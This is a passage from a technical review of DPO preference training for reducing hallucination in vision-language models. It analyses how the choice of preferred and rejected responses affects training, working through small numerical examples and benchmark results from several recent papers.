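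Even a corrected proof would reveal little about off-policy data. It makes no assumption about who wrote the training word or how probable it was, so the same equation would hold if the VLM had written it. The remark also requires $c$ to differ from $z$, which excludes the training word, the one that matters most. In the three-word example, a step of $\eta=0.1$ on "spoon" raises its probability from 0.300 to 0.326 and lowers that of "fork" from 0.600 to 0.574. With more steps, "spoon" overtakes "fork", which meets the paper's definition of success. The ablation therefore supports on-policy preferred responses much more strongly than the theory does.

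### Quality and origin

A preferred response that comes from the model can still be poor, so its quality needs a separate test. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter text-only model. They evaluated it with AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline and corrects for length. The model's win rate before preference training was 12.7 percent.

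On UltraFeedback, the larger of their two data sets, they first used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the preferred one. The win rate rose from 25.8 to 36.5 percent as the preferred response improved from the second-worst to the best. When they instead used the best response as the preferred one and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 percent. In another test, they kept exactly the same preferred responses and swapped only the rejected ones, and the difference was 0.8 to 1.4 points. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had already argued that DPO is more sensitive to the quality of preferred responses than to that of rejected ones, and its method discards pairs whose preferred response is of low quality.

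The formula for $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ helps to explain why the rejected response might matter less. In the three-word example, the reference model gives "fork" 0.6, "spoon" 0.3 and "knife" 0.1. If $\beta=1$ and the preferred responses use "spoon" 98 percent of the time and each of the other words 1 percent of the time, the probability of "fork" ends at 1 percent when the rejected responses come from the reference model. It ends at 2 percent when the rejected responses instead use "knife" 98 percent of the time and each of the other words 1 percent. The preferred responses raise "spoon" so much that "fork" nearly disappears either way. These are the results of unlimited training, whereas after the single update considered earlier, the choice of rejected word made a large difference.

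These results apply only partly to hallucination. AlpacaEval mainly measures whether a judge likes an answer. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, the UltraFeedback score ranged from 58.6 to 62.2 when the rejected response changed and from 56.1 to 62.2 when the preferred response changed. The rejected response therefore mattered more, relative to the preferred one, than it did on AlpacaEval. Pan and colleagues also varied how good the responses were, not whether Tulu 3 would have written them, so these tests don't measure the value of rejecting a model's own mistakes.

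They did test on-policy data separately. Replacing 10 percent of the UltraFeedback pairs raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 percent when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 percent when they were mediocre. They describe the added data as on-policy rejected responses, but their algorithm can use the model's answer as either half of the pair, so the gain could come from either. The algorithm samples eight answers from the model and takes the best. If this answer scores above the original preferred response, it becomes the preferred response and the original becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, the model's answer becomes the rejected response.

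### Why samples need a judge

Pan and colleagues also analyse training with fixed preferred responses and rejected responses sampled continually from the current policy. One might expect this to suppress the model's mistakes directly, but the average push from the rejected samples is zero at first. Dropping $x$ and $m$ from the notation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\sum_y\pi(y)\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0$$

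The samples include both correct and wrong answers, and pushing all of them down in proportion to their probability changes nothing on average. For small $\beta$, this form of DPO is therefore close to ordinary imitation of the preferred responses with a KL penalty. In the experiments, imitation alone reached a win rate of 35.8 percent on UltraFeedback, and this form of DPO reached 37.6 percent. On the smaller data set, the win rates were 18.7 and 19.0 percent.

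The calculation changes if a judge keeps only the wrong samples. Let $W$ be the set of wrong answers and $P_W$ their total probability under the policy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)\mid y\in W]=\frac{1}{P_W}\sum_{y\in W}\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla\log P_W$$

Sampling responses from the model, judging them, and training against the wrong ones lowers the total probability of a wrong answer. The lost probability must go to correct answers, including those in the model's own words. Rejecting the model's mistakes can therefore help even when the preferred response is in a style that the model never adopts.

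This distinction helps to interpret a comparison by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on COCO captions, always using the human caption as the preferred response. The rejected response was either a slightly altered caption from GPT-4 or a caption from the VLM itself. To get the VLM's captions, they generated five candidates with beam search, which looks for highly probable outputs, and randomly picked one that differed from the human caption.

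They tested ordinary DPO and their own variant, CW-DPO, which reduces the influence of rejected responses that the model finds improbable. The scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's phrases match those in human captions:

| Rejected response | DPO | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | 137.2 | 142.6 |
| Sampled from the VLM by beam search | 135.5 | 140.8 |

GPT-4's captions gave better results with both losses. With the VLM's captions, ordinary DPO left the model below the 136.8 it had scored before preference training. This seems at first to contradict the case for rejecting the model's own responses.

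However, nobody checked whether the VLM's captions were wrong. A 72-billion-parameter model can often describe a photograph correctly in words that differ from the human caption. Beam search makes this more likely, because it selects captions to which the model assigns high probability. Training with a correct caption as the rejected response lowers that caption's probability. GPT-4's captions, by contrast, contained deliberate changes. The experiment therefore compares intended errors with unchecked samples, and it provides little evidence about how either would compare with the model's confirmed mistakes.

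CIDEr is also a weak measure of hallucination, because a caption that mentions a fork instead of a spoon can still share most of its phrases with a human caption. The result shows that a trainer shouldn't treat every model output as a mistake, which is consistent with the calculation above, but not that editors choose better errors.

Other controlled tests of rejected responses in VLMs have similar gaps. When Wadhawan and colleagues switched VaPR's editor from GPT-4o to Qwen3-32B, performance barely changed, although the average edit distance rose to 10 and the length gap to 6 tokens. This suggests that the choice between two outside editors matters little, but neither set of rejected responses came from the VLM being trained.

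*Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (2024) compares two ways of building pairs by replacing selected parts of responses. One replaces parts of both the preferred and the rejected response. The other changes only the preferred response and rejects the VLM's original answer. Replacing parts of both worked better, so an ordinary answer is not always the best one to reject, perhaps because it contains too few errors. The two methods differ in both the source and the severity of the errors, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

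The evidence for rejecting real mistakes therefore still comes mainly from the experiments described earlier, where, for example, a model's own hallucinations worked better than GPT-4o's and SENTINEL showed a small loss after rewording. For the preferred half, Yu, Xu and colleagues' ablation is good evidence that the model's own clean answers work better than reference answers. It is less clear how much of that advantage comes from the answers' higher probability and how much from matching style.

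### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the wording and the error independently while keeping the facts in each pair the same. It would start with prompts for which the VLM produces both a clean answer and a confirmed mistake. Suppose its clean answer is "A plate of broccoli and carrots, with a spoon beside it" and its mistake is to write "fork" instead of "spoon". Another model could reword the clean answer as "Broccoli and carrots share a plate, and a spoon lies alongside." Checkers would confirm that both versions make the same claims.

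The trainer would then compare three sets of pairs that all reject the fork:

| Preferred wording | Rejected wording | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | The model's | Baseline |
| Another writer's | The model's | Improbable wording and mismatched style together |
| Another writer's | Another writer's | Improbable wording without mismatched style |

If the main obstacle is that the preferred response is improbable, both sets with another writer's wording should do badly. If the main obstacle is style, only the set with mismatched wording should do badly. Using several paraphrases with different log probabilities would also show whether performance drops at a threshold, as Yang and colleagues' definition implies, or declines gradually.

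To test the rejected half, the trainer would repeat each set with an error that the model rarely makes, such as a knife instead of a fork. The rest of the sentence, its length and the seriousness of the error would have to stay the same, as would the images, judge, loss and number of updates. The trainer would also have to tune the learning rate separately for each set, because a rate too low for improbable responses could make the model seem unable to learn them. Any difference in results would then come from whether the error is the model's own.

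A further run on each set would add imitation training on the preferred responses before DPO. If Yang and colleagues are right about why OPA-DPO works, this stage should increase the benefit of DPO most when the preferred responses are improbable. If it instead lowers hallucination by about the same amount in every set, the benefit comes from the extra supervised training.

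## How close the rejected response should be to the preferred one

Writing "fork" for "spoon" is close to the truth in every sense. It changes one word, it misidentifies one small object, and the model is likely to do it. Researchers often put all of this on a single scale from easy pairs to hard ones, but similarity of wording, severity of the error and probability under the model can come apart. Compare four rejected responses to "A plate of broccoli and carrots, with a spoon beside it":

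| Rejected response | Wording | Error | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A plate of broccoli and carrots, with a fork beside it." | One word differs | Mild | High |
| "A plate of broccoli and carrots, with a rifle beside it." | One word differs | Severe | Very low |
| "Broccoli and carrots share a plate, and a fork lies alongside." | Most words differ | Mild | Low |
| "Two men are riding a motorcycle down a street." | Nearly all words differ | Severe | Very low |

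VaPR's edit distances measure only the first of these properties. If the rejected response is too far from the preferred one, the model can tell them apart without learning anything about cutlery. If it is too close, lowering its probability may also lower the probability of the preferred response.

### Learning too much from easy pairs

In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90 percent of BPO, a set of 180,000 pairs, and tracked the implicit rewards on the remaining 10 percent. Some of BPO's rejected responses contain injected errors, and others contain errors provoked by weakening the image. Among four groups of held-out pairs, sorted by difficulty, the rewards grew fastest in the easiest group and stayed lowest in the hardest.

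This has been called over-fitting, but the model had never trained on the held-out pairs, so it could not have memorised them. The benchmark results are better evidence of harm. After ordinary DPO, accuracy on GQA, a test of reasoning about photographs, fell from 62.0 to 45.3 percent.

Difficulty-aware DPO (DA-DPO) estimates how easy each pair is from two gaps between the preferred and rejected responses, one in CLIP similarity to the image and the other in log probability under LLaVA-1.5-7B. The method therefore mixes a rough measure of the visual error with a measure of probability, and it ignores wording. Length also affects the second gap, because the log probabilities are sums over tokens. Twenty extra tokens at −0.5 each make a rejected response look 10 nats worse.

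A normal distribution function converts each gap to a number between 0 and 1, according to where it falls in the data set. DA-DPO then averages the two numbers, giving more weight to the model that more often scores the preferred response higher. If the result is $e$, from 0 for the hardest pairs to 1 for the easiest, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big((1+e)\,M\big)$$

DA-DPO multiplies the margin $M$ by $1+e$, which is the same as using a larger $\beta$ for easier pairs. The gradient with respect to $M$ has size $(1+e)\,\sigma(-(1+e)M)$, which starts at 0.5 for the hardest pairs and 1.0 for the easiest. Easy pairs therefore have more influence at first, and the model learns them quickly. Once the margin passes about 0.9, they have less influence than hard pairs with the same margin. At a margin of 2, the gradient is 0.12 for the hardest pairs and 0.04 for the easiest.

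The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Training | AMBER, hallucination rate (%) | AMBER, coverage (%) | GQA (%) | SEED-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| DPO | 35.7 | 58.4 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| DA-DPO | 28.0 | 57.4 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

DA-DPO hallucinated less than DPO with nearly the same coverage, and it kept most of the original model's general ability. On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a newer model, DA-DPO had a hallucination rate of 51.8 percent, compared with 59.0 percent for DPO, and coverage of 64.1 percent, compared with 66.5 percent.

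It is less certain that easy pairs were the problem. The scores average about 0.5, so DA-DPO raises the effective $\beta$ from 0.2 to about 0.3 for a typical pair, and a larger $\beta$ keeps any model closer to its starting point. Qiu and colleagues compare it with DPO at 0.2, so the larger $\beta$ may explain some of the difference. They also deleted the easiest pairs and trained on the rest with ordinary DPO. Deleting half of them raised GQA accuracy from 45.3 to 56.3 percent but lowered SEED-Bench accuracy from 57.7 to 52.2 percent. If easy pairs had caused all the damage, both scores should have recovered.

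A larger average $\beta$ cannot fully explain the results either. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the CLIP model with a bigger one, which leaves the average about the same, SEED-Bench accuracy dropped to 56.2 percent. The individual scores seem to matter, unless results vary a lot between runs.

### Random and selected errors in text-only models

Two studies of language models without images bear on the same question. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, used MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions with four options each. The preferred response was the text of the correct option, and the rejected response was one of the three wrong options, drawn at random. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the correct answers alone. These are the percentages of test questions on which the answer matched the correct one exactly:

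| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 56.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 77.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5 | 57.0 | 64.0 |

DPO did worse than imitation on the two stronger models and better on the weakest. Tanna and Jindal conclude that a model learns little from an arbitrary wrong answer if it is already competent in the subject. The training loss fits this account. For Phi-3-mini, it fell to 0.066 around step 400, which corresponds to a margin of about 2.7, so the pairs had lost most of their influence on training by then.

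But the exception for the weak model is not well supported. Each DPO figure comes from a single run, and on a second measure, which credits overlapping words, DPO scored below imitation on all three models. The study also has no run with deliberately chosen near-misses, so it cannot show that better rejected answers would have helped. The wrong options in a medical exam are hardly random text, since the question writer presumably meant them to tempt students.

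*Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) compares hard negatives with randomly selected rejected responses in mathematics. The researchers sampled several worked solutions to each problem and scored them with an automatic verifier that checks for six kinds of fault: drifting from the reference solution, missing or surplus steps, steps in the wrong order, contradictions, wrong formulas or arithmetic, and a wrong final answer. They chose as hard negatives solutions that the model was confident about and that were close to a correct one but had flawed reasoning. They report that training on these beat DPO with random selection and uniform weights on two standard sets of problems, for three families of models with about 1.5 billion parameters.

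The selection was not the only difference, because Lu, Zhu and Yu also weighted the samples. Before normalising, the weight of a solution is

$$\text{wrongness}+(1-c)+\frac{p}{100}$$

where wrongness is a weighted sum of the six fault scores, $c$ is the model's confidence in the final answer, and $p$ is the perplexity of the whole solution, which is higher when the model finds the text less probable. The selection looks for solutions the model believes in, while the last two terms favour the ones it doubts. A perplexity of 150 contributes 1.5, more than the other terms usually can. The comparison supports choosing rejected responses with some care, but it leaves open whether confident mistakes are the right choice.

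### How a close pair can lower both responses

Likelihood displacement, the fall of the preferred response's probability while the margin grows, is the main argument against very close pairs. A single small step of training shows when it happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\eta$ the learning rate. To first order,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx\eta\beta\,\sigma(-M)\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

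$$\Delta M\approx\eta\beta^2\sigma(-M)\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$$

The second expression is never negative, so the margin grows or stays the same. The first is negative when $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. Two similar sentences depend on the parameters in similar ways, which makes the dot product large.

Similarity alone does not make the preferred response lose probability. The rejected response must also have the longer gradient, because the dot product cannot exceed $\|g_w\|\|g_l\|$. This is more likely when the rejected response contains improbable words, since the gradient of a word's log probability grows as the word becomes less likely. The riskiest rejected response is therefore one that copies the preferred wording but that the model is very unlikely to write.

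For example, the tomato sentence can make the words it shares with the preferred response less likely, even though the opposite pushes on them seemed to cancel earlier. Suppose "spoon" has a probability of 0.3 after "carrots" and 0.2 after "tomatoes". Raising the log probability of a word with probability $p$ pushes its logit up by $1-p$, so the preferred response pushes "spoon" up by 0.7 and the rejected one pushes it down by 0.8. If the model used the same logit in both places, that logit would fall by 0.1 overall. "Carrots" still gains where the sentences diverge, but in a long description, the losses on the many shared words that follow can add up to more than that gain.

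Through the squeezing effect, much of the probability that the preferred response loses may go to "fork".

### Scaling down the rejected reward

The simplest remedy is to push the rejected response down less hard than the preferred one goes up. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply its implicit reward by a number $f$ slightly below 1:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-f\,r_l)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. In the tomato example, the downward push on "spoon" becomes $0.8f$. At $f=0.95$ the net push on the word is still downward, by 0.06, and it turns upward when $f$ falls below 0.875.

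Scaling usually makes the preferred response more likely than DPO would, but it also usually reduces the margin. Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that, compared with one step of DPO, one step of their method changes the preferred log probability by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\,g_w\cdot g_l$ and a smoothed measure of the margin by an amount proportional to $(1-f)(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2)$. They calculated both amounts for Llama 3-8B, a text-only model, on test pairs from UltraFeedback. The first was positive for 71.4 percent of the pairs, and the second was negative for 81.7 percent.

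UltraFeedback contains some very close pairs. In one, both responses are the single word "Female." In another, the rejected response differs only in leaving out that Dan is the protagonist. These pairs are risky as much because the rejected response contains no error as because the wording is shared, since the model has nothing to learn and every training update acts on correct text. Razin and colleagues, who named likelihood displacement in 2024, proposed filtering the data, according to Yang, Jiang and colleagues.

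With $f=0.95$, perplexity on the preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after ordinary DPO, so each token of a preferred response was on average about four times as probable. This was the intended effect, but the model's own answers improved much less. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o graded, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 after DPO and 6.74 with $f=0.9$, but 6.44 with $f=0.95$ and 6.12 with $f=0.5$. For Qwen 2-7B, no fixed value of $f$ beat DPO's 6.88, although raising $f$ gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04. With $f=1.05$, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

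### ACPO's changing penalty

In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to VLMs. They argue that displacement is especially harmful there because the words the two responses share often describe the image correctly. As these words lose probability, the model relies instead on what is common in text.

Their method, asymmetric constrained preference optimisation (ACPO), recalculates the scaling factor during training. Let $|y|$ be the length of a response in tokens. The target margin is $\tau=0.1\,(|y_w|+|y_l|)$, and the loss is

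$$-\log\sigma(r_w-\hat\alpha\, r_l),\qquad \hat\alpha=\text{clip}\left(\frac{r_w-\tau}{r_l}\right)$$

In theory $\hat\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, but Huang and colleagues keep it between 0.3 and 0.95. The optimiser treats it as a constant. If the rejected reward is negative, $\hat\alpha$ stays at its upper limit until the margin reaches the target and then falls. For two responses of 50 tokens, the target is 10. If the preferred response has a reward of 4 and the rejected one −12, the margin is 16, $\hat\alpha$ is 0.5, and the rejected response gets half the usual push.

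By that point, however, the pair has almost no effect on training. Whenever $\hat\alpha$ lies between its limits, the expression inside $\sigma$ equals the target, so the pair's weight is $\sigma(-10)$, about 0.00005. If the penalty is calculated separately for each pair, changing it can make a real difference only for short answers. A pair of five-token answers has a target of 1 and still has a weight of 0.27 when it reaches that target. Huang and colleagues' formula is for a single pair, but they describe computing the factor for each batch. One factor would then apply to every pair in the batch, including those with small margins, and the effect could be much larger.

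When the rejected response has gained probability since the start of training, its reward is positive, the fraction is usually negative, and $\hat\alpha$ drops to 0.3. This has the odd effect that ACPO penalises a rejected response least when its probability has risen. The weaker penalty may help the preferred response's probability rise early in training, but Huang and colleagues analyse only the case in which the rejected reward is negative.

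They trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 320,000 pairs of their own. For descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the preferred response, and the model supplied the rejected one, sometimes by continuing the opening of the preferred response without the image. By the end of training, the average rewards were:

| Method | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | about +2 | about −25 | about 27 |
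| ACPO | about +10 | about −20 | about 30 |

Under DPO the preferred reward rose at first and then declined. Huang and colleagues call this a collapse, which overstates the decline. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward of +2 means that the log-probability of preferred responses was still 20 nats higher on average than before training. ACPO prevented the decline without reducing the margin. A constant factor of 0.95, as in DPO-Shift, gave about half of ACPO's gain in preferred reward.

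The benchmark results also favour ACPO. The 14B model's score on POPE fell from 88.48 to 86.89 with DPO and rose to 89.22 with ACPO. On MM-IFEval, which tests how well a model follows detailed instructions, it scored 0.48 before training, 0.50 after DPO and 0.57 after ACPO. A version of ACPO with a fixed target instead of the length-based one scored 88.51 on POPE, so most of the recovery on that benchmark didn't depend on adjusting for length. The gentler penalty therefore helped on one private data set, in which many responses probably share their openings, but these tests don't show that displacement caused the hallucinations. Other methods also support protecting the preferred response, since the anchors in mDPO and IC-VCO serve the same purpose and improved results too.

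### Sparing the correct words in a rejected response

Both methods reduce the penalty on every word of the rejected response, including the wrong ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces UE-DPO, which tries to reduce it only for the useful words. UE-DPO compares the model's logits for the original image and a noisy copy to find the 40 percent of tokens in a rejected response whose logits depend most on the clear image, and treats those tokens as visual knowledge worth keeping.

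UE-DPO then finds the token $\hat a$ that the model is most likely to write when given the noisy image. For a token $a$ in the response, the uncertainty is the logit of $\hat a$ minus the logit of $a$, both given the clear image. A high value means that the model still favours a token suggested by language patterns, even with the clear image. The method reduces the penalty on the selected tokens by up to 30 percent, with larger reductions where the uncertainty is higher. In preferred responses, it instead selects the 40 percent of tokens that depend least on the image and strengthens the training signal that makes the uncertain ones more likely, by up to 30 percent.

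Separate tests of the two halves gave these AMBER hallucination rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Change to DPO | RLHF-V data (%) | RLAIF-V data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 13.4 |
| Weaker push on rejected tokens | 21.7 | 14.1 |
| Stronger push on preferred tokens | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Both | 17.4 | 12.5 |

Sparing words in the rejected response helped slightly on one data set and hurt slightly on the other. Nearly all of UE-DPO's benefit came from how it treats the preferred response. One weakness is that a word can depend on the image and still be wrong. If the VLM mistakes carrots for tomatoes because of their colour, "tomatoes" depends on the image, so UE-DPO may spare the wrong word.

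The loss applies the token factors to the policy's log probabilities but not to the reference model's, so the margin is no longer zero at the start of training. Suppose each response has 40 selected tokens, each with a log probability of −1, and the factors average 1.15 for preferred tokens and 0.85 for rejected ones. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin then starts at −1.2 and the pair's gradient weight at 0.77 instead of 0.5. This complicates the comparison, because some of the gain may come from the larger weight on every pair.

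### Weighting pairs by severity

A trainer might instead want to penalise worse errors more heavily. In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues use GPT-4V to correct a VLM's description and label each false sentence with the kinds of error it contains. A sentence with one kind of error scores 1, each further kind adds 0.5, and an error about an object multiplies the result by 1.2.

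The VLM then checks its own sentence. The score is multiplied by 0.5 if the VLM detects the mistake unaided, by 1 if it does so only when given GPT-4V's explanation, and by 1.5 if it still finds nothing wrong. In one example, the VLM reported a child sitting behind a woman when two children were sitting next to her. It missed these errors of number and position, and the sentence scored 2.25. An error in the colour of a car, which the VLM detected, scored 0.5.

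The self-check measures the model's confidence in an error more than the error's seriousness. The fork would score 1.8 if the VLM were highly confident in it, while a rifle that the VLM classified as false would score 0.6. In practice the measure favours confident mistakes, which is close to the argument for choosing rejected responses whose errors have high probability under the model.

Xu and colleagues average the sentence scores, weighted by length, and multiply the rejected reward by the result, $s$. The loss has the same form as DPO-Shift's, but $s$ can be well above 1. At $s=1.5$, the net push on "spoon" in the tomato example would worsen from −0.1 to −0.5. Llama's breakdown at 1.05 suggests that such a large $s$ should be dangerous. Training still stayed stable here, perhaps because many scores are below 1, the data set has only 5,000 examples, and the preferred responses are light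 corrections of the model's own text.

| Training for LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR, response level | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 58 |
| DPO, random images | 6.1 | 51 |
| DPO, selected images | 5.6 | 49 |
| With severity scores in the loss | 4.5 | 44 |
| With severity scores in the loss and the image encoder | 4.1 | 41 |

The selected images are those whose descriptions by the model changed most when noise was added. In the last row, the method also amplifies the image regions that the corrected sentences mention. Ordinary DPO accounts for nearly all the improvement on CHAIR. On MMHal-Bench, adding severity to the loss corrected about five more answers out of 96. Xu and colleagues don't report AMBER's coverage score, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model saying less.

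Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, use severity as a required margin. If $S$ is the average severity of the errors in the rejected response, from 1 for minor to 3 for major, their loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(M-0.5\,\beta\,\frac{S}{3}\right)$$

Unlike a multiplier, the extra term doesn't change the balance between the two pushes. It only gives the pair more weight for longer. With $\beta=0.1$, however, it shifts the margin by at most 0.05, so a pair with major errors starts with a weight of 0.512 and one with minor errors starts with 0.504. The factor would have to be raised from 0.5 to 20 to give the worst pairs a starting weight of 0.88.

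It would be surprising if so small a change had much effect, and the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B give no sign that it did:

| Training | Pairs | Object HalBench, response level (%) | AMBER, hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.0 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 8,386 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| Severity multiplier, as in HSA-DPO | 8,386 | 38.0 | 25.1 |
| Severity margin, first judging prompt | 8,062 | 36.0 | 25.5 |
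| Severity margin, second judging prompt | 7,874 | 40.3 | 26.9 |

For the last two rows, Alqahtani and colleagues also had other models check the pairs and repair some of the preferred responses. These two versions use the same loss, but on Object HalBench their results differ from each other by more than either differs from ordinary DPO. Only the multiplier and ordinary DPO used identical pairs, and in that comparison weighting by severity made no difference. In the original HSA-DPO experiments, on a larger model, the multiplier helped only a little. Together, these results give little support for weighting by severity.

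### Moderate distance

If both extremes are bad, the best rejected response might be a moderately bad one. The most direct test comes from *DA-DPO*. Qiu and colleagues split BPO into quarters by the gap between the two responses and ran ordinary DPO on samples from each. They did this once with CLIP's measure of the gap and once with LLaVA's. The table gives response-level rates for Object HalBench and hallucination rates for AMBER, in percent:

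| Gap between the responses | CLIP gap: Object HalBench | CLIP gap: AMBER | LLaVA gap: Object HalBench | LLaVA gap: AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 41.3 | 37.6 | 46.7 | 35.4 |
| Second quarter | 43.0 | 37.5 | 42.3 | 32.3 |
| Third quarter | 51.0 | 37.9 | 48.3 | 30.5 |
| Largest quarter | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.3 | 32.4 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the second quarter works best, but only some of their results support this. When CLIP measured the gap, the closest pairs did best on Object HalBench, and AMBER scores barely differed between the quarters, although coverage was 62.0 percent with the closest pairs and 55.0 percent with the most distant. When LLaVA's probabilities measured it, the second quarter did best on one benchmark and the third on the other. So a rule such as "choose a moderately bad response" means little unless it specifies how to measure badness.

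Qiu and colleagues suspect that results were weaker in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps because some of the rejected responses there are correct. This is plausible, because the gap can be negative, and the smallest values include pairs in which the scoring model rated the rejected response higher. A trainer who looks for ever closer pairs will collect more and more correct responses mislabelled as errors. Checking the labels may therefore help more than keeping a fixed distance between the preferred and rejected responses.

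Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026), in *S2H-DPO*, set a minimum distance between the preferred and rejected responses. They train VLMs to answer questions about several images at once. For questions such as "Caption the image containing a peacock", the preferred response describes only that image. To produce the rejected response, they give a captioning model the images and a prompt that names no target. They discard the quarter of pairs whose responses are most similar in meaning, since the general caption may have described the peacock by chance.

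The name stands for "simple to hard", but the levels refer to the difficulty of the questions, not the closeness of the responses. First-level questions name one image to look at, second-level questions require a comparison of named images, and third-level questions require the model to search for the right image. Training on the levels in order worked less well than training on the second level alone. LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 43.7 percent on three multi-image benchmarks before training, 44.8 percent after the first level followed by the second, 45.6 percent after all three in order, and 48.1 percent after the second level alone. Shukla and colleagues suggest that the easy questions teach the model to rely on being told which image to look at.

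APASI's schedule had seemed to support starting with obvious errors. Both results can be right, because APASI kept the task the same throughout, whereas the first level of S2H-DPO trains a habit that then counts against the model on the harder questions.

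## Fixed data, repeated rounds and continuous sampling

A rejected response can contain the mistake the model is most likely to make when training starts, but by the end the model may rarely make it. Most of the methods described so far collect their pairs once and keep training on them. A trainer can instead sample new responses from the updated model, either between rounds or at every step. Both options require more computation, and whether they are worth it depends on how quickly old pairs become less useful and whether training on them for too long does harm.

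### How a mistake goes stale

Take the three-word example again, with a trainer who prefers "spoon" to "fork", and suppose each update moves both trained logits by 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the pair develops like this:

| Updates | Fork | Spoon | Knife | Margin | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
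| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 0.27 |

After two updates, the model wrongly writes "knife" more often than "fork", but no pair in the data includes "knife". After five updates, it writes "fork" about once in 11,000 answers, yet the pair that rejects "fork" still has more than half its original weight. The weight depends only on the margin, and at this $\beta$ the log probabilities have to move 10 nats apart to produce a margin of 1. DPO therefore keeps training against a mistake that the model now rarely makes.

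In a real response, more words differ, so the margin grows faster and the pair loses its weight sooner. The arithmetic can't show how many updates a mistake lasts in a real VLM. To measure this, a trainer would have to pause training every few hundred updates, sample answers to the same prompts and count how many of the collected mistakes still appear.

### The squeezing effect

Continuing to train on a stale pair can do worse than waste time. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed what happens when training pushes down a word that the model already considers unlikely. Lowering the log probability of a word $y$ by a unit step changes the logit of each word $k$ by

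$$\Delta s_k=p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

Every word except $y$ gains in proportion to its current probability, so the likeliest word gains most. If the word pushed down had little probability to lose, much of what the likeliest word gains has to come from the other words. The table adds a rifle, which starts with a probability close to zero:

| Word pushed down | Fork | Spoon | Knife |
|---|---|---|---|
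| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Fork | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Knife | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Rifle | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Pushing down "knife" makes "fork" more likely and "spoon", the right answer, less likely. Pushing down "rifle" barely lowers the probability of "rifle", and "fork" gains entirely at the expense of "spoon" and "knife". "Spoon" gains only when the trainer pushes down "fork", the model's actual mistake. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple softmax classifier that the word pushed down always loses probability and the most likely remaining word always gains. The other words usually lose probability when the distribution is sharply peaked, as it often is in a trained language model.

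In the earlier calculation, preferring "spoon" to "knife" left the logit of "fork" unchanged only because both words followed the same text, so their effects on that logit cancelled. Ren and Sutherland make the same point, and add that the effects no longer cancel once the preceding texts differ.

Suppose the rejected response is "A bowl of salad, with a knife beside it", which first differs from the preferred response at the second word. The text before "knife" is then "A bowl of salad, with a". The preferred response has no word following that same text to cancel the push, so the logit for "fork" rises there.

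Whether this matters elsewhere depends on how far the update carries over. Take any other text that ends in "with a", and assume the same three probabilities throughout. Let $\kappa_w$ and $\kappa_l$ be the shares of the updates to the preferred and rejected responses that carry over to it. The fork's logit then changes by

$$0.6\,(\kappa_l-\kappa_w)$$

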